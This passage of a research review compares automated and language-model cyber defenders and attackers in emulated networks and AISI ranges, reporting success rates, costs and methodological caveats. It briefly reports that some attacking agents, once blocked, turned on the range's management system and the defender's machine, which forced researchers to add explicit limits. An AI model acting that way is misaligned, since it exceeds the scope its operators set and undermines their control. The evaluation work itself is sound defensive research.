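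The amount of performance agents lose when moved between platforms varies considerably. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a 66% success rate for policies moved from the original CybORG simulator to its matching emulator. For attacking agents, *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) reports no loss between closely matched platforms, but a drop in win rate from 60.5% to 45.2% in another transfer.

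### Earlier tests on emulated networks

Nyberg and colleagues found five earlier papers that had trained and tested defenders on emulated networks, each with fewer than ten machines. A team led by Eider Iturbe used four machines and a measurement system, and gave the defender 13 kinds of action. The attacker was the only user, and the paper does not mention false alarms. Two related papers used networks of five machines. Another used four machines and seven kinds of action, and a follow-up applied almost the same method to a different network.

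All five papers assume that the network layout never changes. In three of them, the defender's input has a fixed place for each machine or attack step, so adding a machine means retraining the defender. The other two add up the alerts from the whole network, which keeps the input the same size, but the input no longer shows where the alerts came from, and the defender's list of actions is still fixed.

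Other researchers have built larger emulated networks out of containers. In *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) ran attacks on a container copy of a company network and recorded how many alerts each machine produced with and without an intruder. They built their simulator from these measurements, so its alerts were about as unreliable as the emulated ones. They then trained defenders in the simulator and tested them on the container copy. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) describes a similar copy with 64 servers.

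A British defence research programme has also moved a trained defender from a simulator, PrimAITE, to a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues relay that the move had some success but required a great deal of engineering. QinetiQ, which evaluated the defender, adds in *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* that differences between the two environments' configurations affected the transfer. It gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much performance the defender lost.

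### The ADS-24 network and its attacker

The Crate experiment used a network called ADS-24, which belongs to a fictional organisation that tracks aircraft maintenance, buys spare parts, and stores costs and salaries. It has 37 machines, most of them running Windows, in four subnets joined by one firewall. One subnet holds office computers, two hold servers, and the fourth holds the monitoring system, which neither side could touch.

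Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites. A simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines and ran commands, which can look a lot like an attack.

The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses its actions using a mixture of machine learning and hand-written rules. It started from a server called "flightlogs" and had two settings. In the "guided" setting, it ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. In the "exploratory" setting, it chose its targets more randomly and had more kinds of action available.

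The researchers meant to monitor flightlogs like any other machine, but they forgot to install the software and didn't notice until the experiment was over. The defenders could neither see nor disconnect flightlogs, so Lore could always return to it.

In each two-hour run, the defender could take one action every 30 seconds if something had changed. It could power off a machine or isolate it. Isolation blocked traffic to and from other subnets, but an intruder on an isolated office computer could still reach the other office computers. The defender had no command to reverse either action, so a mistake in the first few minutes lost it points until the end of the run.

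### How a defender can cope with a changing network

The Cardiff defender described earlier had learned which position in a list to watch, and it failed when the order changed. Nyberg and colleagues stored their defender's information as a database of facts instead of a list. For the file server, these facts might include its availability rating of 4, its connection to a subnet, and an alert suggesting that someone had tried to change its data.

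Vejde, the software that makes decisions from these facts, first turns them into a graph. Each fact and each object is a node, and a line joins each fact to every object it mentions. Each node starts with a set of numbers that represents its type, then combines them with its neighbours' numbers. In this experiment, the nodes repeated that step four times. The file server's numbers then also reflect what has happened to the things connected to it. Vejde uses the nodes' final numbers to rate how promising each action is on each object.

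The rule for combining numbers is the same for every node, so the defender needs no retraining when a new machine adds nodes to the graph. Vejde also ignores names, so it treats two office computers called "ap01" and "ap02" the same until something happens to one of them, or to something connected to only one of them.

In *Vejde*, Nyberg and Johnson (2025) tested the method on eight families of decision problems, with ten versions of each. On average, the trained agents did about as well on unseen versions as on those they had trained on. But in two of the eight families, agents trained by reinforcement learning did no better than one that acted at random or did nothing. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) instead compresses a network of any size into a fixed-size summary, but its agent was tested only in the CAGE 4 simulator. An earlier MAL-based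 defender, in *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023), was also tested only in simulation.

### What each defender cost

The researchers trained two defenders with Vejde, each on 2 million simulated steps with varied attackers, starting points and layouts. The first trained with perfectly accurate alerts. The second, the noise-trained defender, trained with 1% rates of false and missed alerts for each attack step. The researchers compared both defenders with a hand-written policy, which acted against any machine with an alert, and with doing nothing. There were 134 runs, about 30 for each automated defender.

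The cost of a run combines losses from compromise and from disruption, as in the earlier scoring example. These are the averages, and lower is better:

| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, with users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written policy | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
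| Noise-trained | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

The noise-trained defender had 29–39% lower costs than the hand-written policy in all four conditions. The other trained defender had higher costs than the hand-written policy in all four, so reinforcement learning alone did not guarantee a better result. People did best among those who actually defended the network, with an average cost about half the noise-trained defender's against Guided and a third of it against Exploratory.

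Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender and slightly better than people did on average. Guided takes over few valuable machines, and switching anything off incurs a large penalty. Exploratory does much more damage, so a defender has more to prevent.

The noise-trained defender was less dependable than its averages suggest. Against Exploratory with users, the standard deviation of its cost was 4,745, compared with 1,467 for the hand-written policy, because in some runs it let Lore into the office computers. If the runs were spread evenly, each average in the table comes from seven or eight of them. On that assumption, the noise-trained defender's lead over the hand-written policy is clear against Guided, but against Exploratory it is two standard errors or less. Its lead over doing nothing against Exploratory is even smaller, at about one and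 a half standard errors. More runs might confirm both leads against Exploratory, but these runs don't establish either.

Some of the difference between the two Vejde defenders may also be due to luck in training. *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, the published data from the experiment, lists only one trained policy of each kind, and retraining KEEP in the CAGE 4 simulator produced very different scores. But luck is unlikely to account for all of the difference, because the noise-trained defender's advantage is large and has an obvious explanation.

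### False alarms explain most of the pattern

Splitting the costs shows where the defenders lost their points. These are the averages with users present:

| Defender | Compromise, Guided | Defence, Guided | Compromise, Exploratory | Defence, Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written policy | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
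| Noise-trained | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

All of them limited the attacker's gains, but the penalties for their defensive actions differed widely. The published data count penalties once a minute, so powering off an office computer, which has an availability rating of 5, for a full 120-minute run incurs a penalty of 600 points. Against Guided, the people's penalties were equivalent to switching off between one and two office computers for the whole run. The noise-trained defender's were equivalent to about seven computers, the hand-written policy's to 13, and the other trained defender's to nearly 20.

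The defender trained with accurate alerts had never seen a false one, so it never learned to discount them. It also reacted to alerts on connected machines, while the hand-written policy reacted only to alerts on the machine itself. The noise-trained defender had learned that an alert may be false. It waited in 94% of its decisions, compared with 88% for the hand-written policy and 85% for the other trained defender.

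The defender's training had still been too easy, because the false-alert rate in ADS-24 with users present was 3.3% per check for each attack step, compared with 1% in the simulator. A rate of 3.3% produces about eight false alerts per attack step in a two-hour run. A simulator built from measured alerts, like Hammar and Stadler's, would have prepared the defender better, although nobody has tested a defender trained this way on ADS-24.

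### Changing the users, the attacker and the layout

Adding simulated users raised costs for every automated defender that took action. Against Guided, the cost rose by about 80% for the noise-trained defender and roughly doubled for the other two. Most of the increase came from unnecessary shutdowns and isolations. Losses to the attacker also rose for the hand-written policy and the defender trained with accurate alerts, perhaps because Lore kept attacking while these defenders dealt with false alarms.

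Against Exploratory, users raised costs by only 5–15%. This attacker scans the office computers even when it can't take them over, so the defenders already faced a stream of alerts there.

The choice of attacker had the largest effect on all the defenders. Changing the layout had no significant effect on any of them, but the changes were small. Of the 37 machines, the researchers only ever removed some or all of the same three, and none of these was a target for Guided. The result shows that the software keeps working when a machine is removed, but it is weak evidence that a defender trained for one company could protect another.

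Whether a defender is worth using also depends on the penalty for compromise. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that this penalty would have to be roughly 30% higher before any automated defender was worth using against Guided. This fits the runs without users, where the average costs imply an increase of about 25% for the noise-trained defender. With users present, the penalty would have to be 3.4 times as high. For the human defenders, a 10% increase would be enough.

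Including a defender that does nothing helps researchers notice when the attacks themselves are failing. Lore malfunctioned for a number of runs, and the researchers thought their defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared these runs with an undefended one. From then on, they started each day with an undefended run to check that the attacks still worked.

### Training on the emulated network itself

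Du and Kiekintveld train their defender, FOE-Dreamer, directly on virtual machines, so it doesn't have to be transferred from a simulator. To make this practical, FOE-Dreamer learns a model of how the network responds and does most of its practice inside that model. The defender separates changes caused by its own actions from those caused by ordinary users, and tries to infer what kind of attacker it is facing.

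The network had eight machines, and training lasted three days on eight copies at once. With runs of 100 five-second steps, that allows at most about 415,000 real steps, a fifth of what Nyberg and colleagues used in simulation. One attacker, Avoidant, retreated when it suspected a decoy, while the other, Enticed, was willing to take the risk. These are the average losses, with five training runs for each learned defender:

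| Defender | Avoidant | Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| Hand-written policy | 138 | 88 |
| Does nothing | 178 | 285 |

Unlike the defenders in ADS-24, FOE-Dreamer clearly beat both the hand-written policy and doing nothing against each attacker. The two experiments used different networks and penalties, so this doesn't show that direct training is the better method. FOE-Dreamer also faced the same two scripted attackers in testing as in training, and its training used a record of what the attacker was really doing, which a company could get from a range but not from a real intrusion.

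Training directly on ADS-24 would have been hard because eight copies of a 37-machine network need far more hardware than eight copies of an eight-machine one, and a larger network probably takes longer to learn. Nyberg and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, training mostly in simulation and then finishing on the real network.

### How strong is the comparison with people?

The five participants all had experience in log analysis. They worked with simulated users present and had the same two commands as the automated defenders. These are their individual results:

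| Person | Attacker | Loss from compromise | Loss from defence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guided | 1,568 | 804 | 2,372 |
| B | Guided | 2,462 | 1,035 | 3,497 |
| C | Guided | 2,393 | 606 | 2,999 |
| D | Exploratory | 2,058 | 1,075 | 3,133 |
| E | Exploratory | 1,554 | 1,063 | 2,617 |

All five did better against the Guided attacker than the noise-trained defender did on average. Their highest cost was 3,497, far below the defender's average of 5,812. The defender's costs against Guided also varied little, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

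But against Guided, two of the three people did slightly worse than if they had done nothing, so a low cost in this condition is poor evidence of skill. Only D and E faced an attacker that made defence worthwhile. They cut the cost by 71% and 76% compared with doing nothing, which is impressive, but they are only two people. The noise-trained defender's results against Exploratory also varied so much that its best runs may have come close to theirs.

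The human participants read the alerts on the monitoring system's own dashboard, whereas the automated defenders received them only after translation into attack steps. If an administrator's routine login and an intruder's login become the same fact in the database, an automated defender cannot learn to tell them apart from that fact alone, but a person might do so by reading the original entry. Better judgement and fuller information may therefore both have helped the people win. Giving people only the translated facts, or giving a program the full alerts, would help to separate the two effects.

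In other ways, the set-up put people at a disadvantage. They had only the dashboard and a simple web form for sending commands, whereas a professional could normally inspect a suspicious machine, ask its user what was going on, or choose a gentler response than disconnecting it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a security team would do with its usual tools.

It is also limited to one network and one attacking program with two settings. Lore attacked for two hours in every run. In most companies, defenders watch for months while almost nothing happens, and people, unlike programs, get tired or bored. Any advantage people have in handling false alarms over two hours might shrink over a long night shift.

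The comparison is even weaker evidence about expertise, because it included no beginners. Experience in log analysis may have taught the participants which alerts to ignore, but a cautious beginner who rarely switched anything off might also have scored well, especially against Guided. The hand-written policy doesn't help show whether experience mattered, since it reacts to every alert regardless of how likely it is to be false. A policy that waited for a second or third alert would have been harder for both the people and the trained defenders to beat.

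## What have language-model agents done in ranges, with and without live defenders?

A language-model agent can start work on an unfamiliar network at once, whereas the trained defenders in the Crate experiment first needed millions of simulated steps. Most tests have used these agents to attack networks that nobody was defending. In 2026 the attackers became so successful that some researchers added defending agents to the same networks.

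### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, simulates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, the range with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026) quotes the later results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

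With only ten runs each, the difference between 6 successes and 3 could easily be luck (the Wilson intervals are 31–83% and 11–60%). The Cooling Tower result is more informative because the newer version completed the whole range, which no model had done before. The April version had got stuck before the industrial part.

By May a model had completed both of AISI's ranges, but neither range was saturated. A 60% success rate leaves room for improvement, and The Last Ones could still distinguish between later models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol did best on that range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

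That comparison also included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's collection of 70 shorter cyber tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model. In general, the gap between open-weight and leading models was wider on the range than on the short tasks. A range therefore seems to test something that short tasks miss, probably the ability to keep a long attack going.

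### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route to the target.

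AISI expected the range to last for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long and cost about two and a half times as much. Testers can still learn from a saturated range by measuring the time and money each success takes.

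Many headlines said that GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours to solve the range, but that was its quickest run, about a third of its median time. Some articles also compared those five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range. Thesis9 points out that this comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take to solve it.

Several test conditions limit what the result means. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result describes what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so an attacker could make mistakes for hours without anyone removing it. The network is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

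A set-up error also let the models reach more of the internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI considers their starting position similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the result is poor evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. All three models probably had the same extra access, in which case the error matters less for comparing them.

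The models had no internet access, so they could not look up solutions or involve outsiders, as agents had in AISI's July incident. According to AISI, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in the comparison above, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. These results suggest that performance on an easier range does not reliably predict performance on a harder one. The two ranges differ in their security controls and in whether they contain a planted route, so it is unclear which difference explains the failure. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

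### Finding a route and following it

A model may fail to take over a network because it found no route or because it could not follow the one it found. *AgentCyberRange*, published by researchers at Fudan University in June 2026, tries to distinguish these failures by giving agents different amounts of help.

Only 43 of the 156 internal machines in its eight ranges are part of an attack route, and the other 113 are decoys. The agent receives the address of an entry point and must break in there first. To show that it controls a machine, it leaves a marker file, sometimes in a place only an administrator can write to. A program checks for the markers, so the agent gets no credit for just claiming success.

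Some of the ranges restart machines to test whether the attacker can keep its access, or run antivirus software that removes malicious files. A few have a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. But these few also differ from the others in size, layout and the skills they require, so comparing them with the others would not isolate the defender's effect.

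The researchers tested six models with a limit of 500 steps and two hours per range. Each model had three attempts without hints:

| Model | Average success rate | Solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% |

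Opus 4.7 also refused to continue in 12 runs, which the researchers left out of its results.

The agent gets one of three levels of help. At the first, it knows only the entry point. At the second, it also has a map of the internal network. At the third, it learns which weaknesses the machines have, or where to look for things such as leaked passwords. If a map raises the score, the agent was having trouble finding its way around. If only the third level raises the score, the agent could reach the machines but didn't see how to attack them. Failures at the third level suggest trouble carrying out the attack.

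The map helped several agents only a little. They still had to work out which machine to attack first and how to get from one to the next. The third level helped more, and GPT-5.5's average rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

The published percentages fit a total of 41 scored machines. On that assumption, GPT-5.5 took over an average of 13 machines without hints and only 19 with the most detailed hints, which described the machines' weaknesses. It may not have attacked all of the other 22, because one failure can block the way to every machine further along the route. The two-hour limit may also have stopped some attacks that were going well.

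The pattern is different in another part of the same benchmark, which tests attacks on individual web applications. There, finding the weakness is a large part of the problem. Hints roughly doubled GPT-5.5's success rate, from 16.1% to 33.0%, and telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. Without such help, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the weaknesses that were two interactions away from the first page, but only 11% of those six away.

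Records of failed runs help explain the results on networks. Agents spent many steps on machines that held nothing useful. In one case they took control of a company's internal wiki but didn't search it thoroughly enough to find the login details for the next system. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed at the same point. Agents could alter a malicious file after antivirus software had removed it, but they repeatedly gave themselves away by setting off honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders.

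These results no longer show what the best models can do. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the study, but GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have appeared since. The two-hour limit in *AgentCyberRange* was also short by later standards. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took more than two and a half times as long. The 31.7% is therefore best read as what a leading model of mid-2026 achieved in two hours. Comparing hint levels would work just as well for newer models.

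### Adding defenders to the same networks

In their April 2026 comparison of the same networks with and without live defenders, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker.

The researchers first tested the attacker without defenders. On a commercial training network with 15 machines, it captured 14 of 27 flags in about eight hours. Another run reached 19, but they counted only 14 because the agent had found published solutions to the other five. On eight other networks, some smaller and some larger, from the open-source collection MHBench, it captured 67 of 164 flags with a limit of one hour per network.

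The researchers then chose two of the MHBench networks and tried three ways of deploying defenders. The first places one agent on a machine that the attacker is likely to pass through, known as a chokepoint. The second places a separate agent on every machine. The third uses one central agent with administrator's rights on all of them. The researchers tried both Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, as the defender. The table gives the flags the attacker captured, and where there is a range, the number depends on the defending model and its position:

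| Defence | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent at a chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central agent | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending chokepoints did little good because the attacker could go around them. The smaller network has two web servers with the same weakness, so when an agent secured one, the attacker used the other. The larger network has ten such servers. In one test, the agent guarded a database that the attacker never reached even when nobody was defending the network.

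The central agent was by far the cheapest complete defence when Opus 4.6 was the defender. It cost $1.31 on the 30-machine network, compared with $63 for 30 separate agents. However, an organisation would have to trust the central agent with control of every machine, and a mistake could affect all of them at once.

This mistake may already have happened in the experiment. On the 30-machine network, the defenders that held the attacker to zero flags did so with firewall rules that made every server unreachable. If only captured flags are counted, this is a perfect defence. If lost availability also counted, it would resemble the defender in the earlier worked example that isolated every machine at the start and scored worst of the three. The result shows that language-model agents can shut a network down faster than an attacker can take it over, which is much easier than defending a network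 people are using.

### Two harder networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, three of whom work at the company CYBER RANGES, also used two more realistic scenarios from that company. One is a company network with about 20 machines. The other has about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a network map, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start, while the attacker had to discover the network.

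| Network | Defender | Time | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Two organisations | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 |
| Two organisations | None, all sessions | About 48 h | 16 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
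| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

On the company network, the attacker won against both defenders. One defender, Opus 4.6, changed the staff's passwords and blocked the attacker's address, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring system. That system had recorded Opus's commands, including the new passwords. The attacker read the new passwords there and gained control of the accounts for the whole network.

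The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. It then failed to change any important passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took as many machines as it had in its better session without a defender. Scoring only the time to detect would have ranked the smaller model far ahead, although its defence achieved almost nothing.

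With Opus 4.6 defending, the attack on the company took about three times as long, which is the best evidence that its defence helped. The attacker also took over 6 machines instead of 11, but this is weaker evidence because it took over only 6 in the first undefended session too, when some of the workstations crashed. There was only one defended run with each model, so the variation between runs is unknown.

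The defence of the two organisations looks more impressive. Opus 4.6 used its head start to remove malware left over from an earlier intrusion and to tighten the firewalls. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block but took nothing.

But the comparison with 16 machines is unfair, because the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take that many. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, it took three. A drop from three to zero is still a good result for the defender, but a much smaller effect than a drop from 16.

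The run with the smaller defender gives another reason to doubt that skilful defence fully explains why the attacker took nothing against Opus 4.6. The smaller model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the organisations' firewalls, and it watched the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker still took nothing. The researchers attribute this mainly to precautions already built into the scenario, such as strong passwords. The attacker had presumably faced the same precautions in its undefended sessions, so either the smaller model's few useful actions mattered or the attacker had an unlucky run.

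According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% figure evidently comes from the company network, where it corresponds to 6 of 11 machines. The range leaves out the chokepoint defences, against which the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags, and the smaller model's failure on the company network. The paper also credits one chokepoint defender with preventing 33% of the captures on the 30-machine network because the attacker missed 10 of the 30 flags, but the attacker had also missed 10 with no defender present.

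### Do live defenders prevent saturation?

AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the most capable models. Zero Energy's results with the two Astra models fit that prediction, even though Zero Energy has stronger security controls. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues go further, arguing that ranges with live defenders will stay difficult as AI improves.

Their experiment can't test this prediction about progress. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run, so the results don't show what happens when both sides improve. A proper test would need at least two generations of attackers and defenders, with every attacker facing every defender.

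The results also show that a range can fail to distinguish between models at the bottom of the scale. An attacker that captures no flags gets the same score whether it came close or never had a chance. The two MHBench networks didn't distinguish between the defenders either, since Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini both got perfect scores, whether with an agent on every machine or with one central agent. Only the company network gave different results for the two models, because the defence there was partly successful.

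Some evidence also suggests that attack and defence don't improve together. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 MHBench flags, yet it matched Opus 4.6 as a defender on the two networks above. Blocking connections evidently takes much less skill than finding a way through them. However, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no statistically significant difference between AI agents' attacking and defending performance in contests where they did both. That result comes from one kind of contest and may not hold as models change.

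A better argument for live defenders is that they test evasion, which undefended ranges do not. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol separate challenges in attacking simulated networks and in evading detection. Astra succeeded in 100% of the network attacks and Sol in 94%, so those challenges can measure almost no further improvement. Astra scored 52% in evasion and Sol 51%. A range that penalizes detection would therefore still be difficult for a model that can solve every undefended range.

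How long a defended range stays difficult depends on its defenders. Defenders that are too weak add little to an undefended range, while every attacker scores zero against ones that are too strong. Testers could use several fixed defenders of increasing strength and report which ones an attacker can beat. They would also need to penalise defenders for cutting off ordinary users, because otherwise a defender could get the best score by disconnecting everything.

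Live attackers also make isolation harder. Some attacking agents in this study targeted the range's management system and the defender's machine after the defenders blocked them, so the researchers had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions.

### Agents that investigate attacks

Most tests of language-model defenders have no live opponent. Many cover threat hunting, searching a network's records for signs of an intruder, or the part of incident response that involves working out what an intruder did. Kassianik and colleagues had agents answer 31 questions about two recorded attacks, one that defaced a website and one that spread ransomware.

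Some models could earn about half the points without seeing the logs, but others could not, which makes their results more informative. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received the answers to earlier questions in the same investigation. The fairest baseline is therefore a model that has those answers but no logs or other tools:

| Model | With logs and tools | With earlier answers only | Difference in points |
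|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 14.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 18.9 |

Fable 5 gained 68.5 points from the evidence, so it must have investigated a good deal. Sol gained only 14.2 points. It may be just as good an investigator, since it had fewer points left to gain, but its high score is less useful for predicting how it would handle an incident it had never read about. The baseline is also imperfect, because the researchers ran it only once per model, and a model that refuses to guess without evidence would score low even if it remembered some answers.

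The models that investigated well also needed fewer searches. Fable 5 made 309 tool calls over the whole test and Opus 4.8 made 603, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0%.

The three GPT-5.6 models scored 12 to 14 points lower when the researchers retested them later in July, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. The researchers can't say whether the account's new status, a change in OpenAI's service or something else caused the drop. A model's name is evidently not enough to identify what was tested, so a published score should include the test date and account type.

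Agents get less guidance in other benchmarks from 2026. According to Kassianik and colleagues, SIABench combines alert sorting with longer investigations of malware, phishing and logs. In Cyber Defense Benchmark, agents conduct an open-ended hunt through raw Windows logs. Such a hunt is closer to a security team's daily work, in which nobody supplies a list of questions and there may be nothing to find.

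### Agents that write new defences

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could stop an attack from working again once investigators knew how it had worked. It used emulated networks that run the same software as real firewalls, switches and routers. One agent suggests a defence, another turns it into changes to the equipment, and a third criticises the changes before the system tries them. The system then repeats the original attack and compares how far it gets with and without the new defence.

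A defence succeeds only if it stops at least part of the attack and leaves the network connected. The second condition would rule out the solution the agents in the 30-machine network chose. The researchers ran 1,782 defence attempts on three networks of different sizes, against four scripted attacks: data theft, ransomware, movement between machines, and smuggling data out through DNS lookups. All the agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

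The team of agents succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. The researchers attribute about three-quarters of the improvement to the division of roles and the rest to the repeated criticism. When they kept successful defences in place and added new ones, the first four together stopped 52% of the attack's steps, and adding more brought no further improvement.

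A success rate of nearly half is encouraging for such a small model, but the standard for success was low. A defence counted as a success even if it stopped only one part of an attack. The connectivity test was one check on the local network and one web request, so a defence could pass while breaking email or the payroll system. A range with simulated users would be more likely to reveal such damage.

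The attacker in *COHORT* also deliberately never changed its plan, so that any difference in results could be attributed to the defence. A live attacker might take another route, as Opus 4.6 did on the six-machine network when it found one web server secured and attacked the other.
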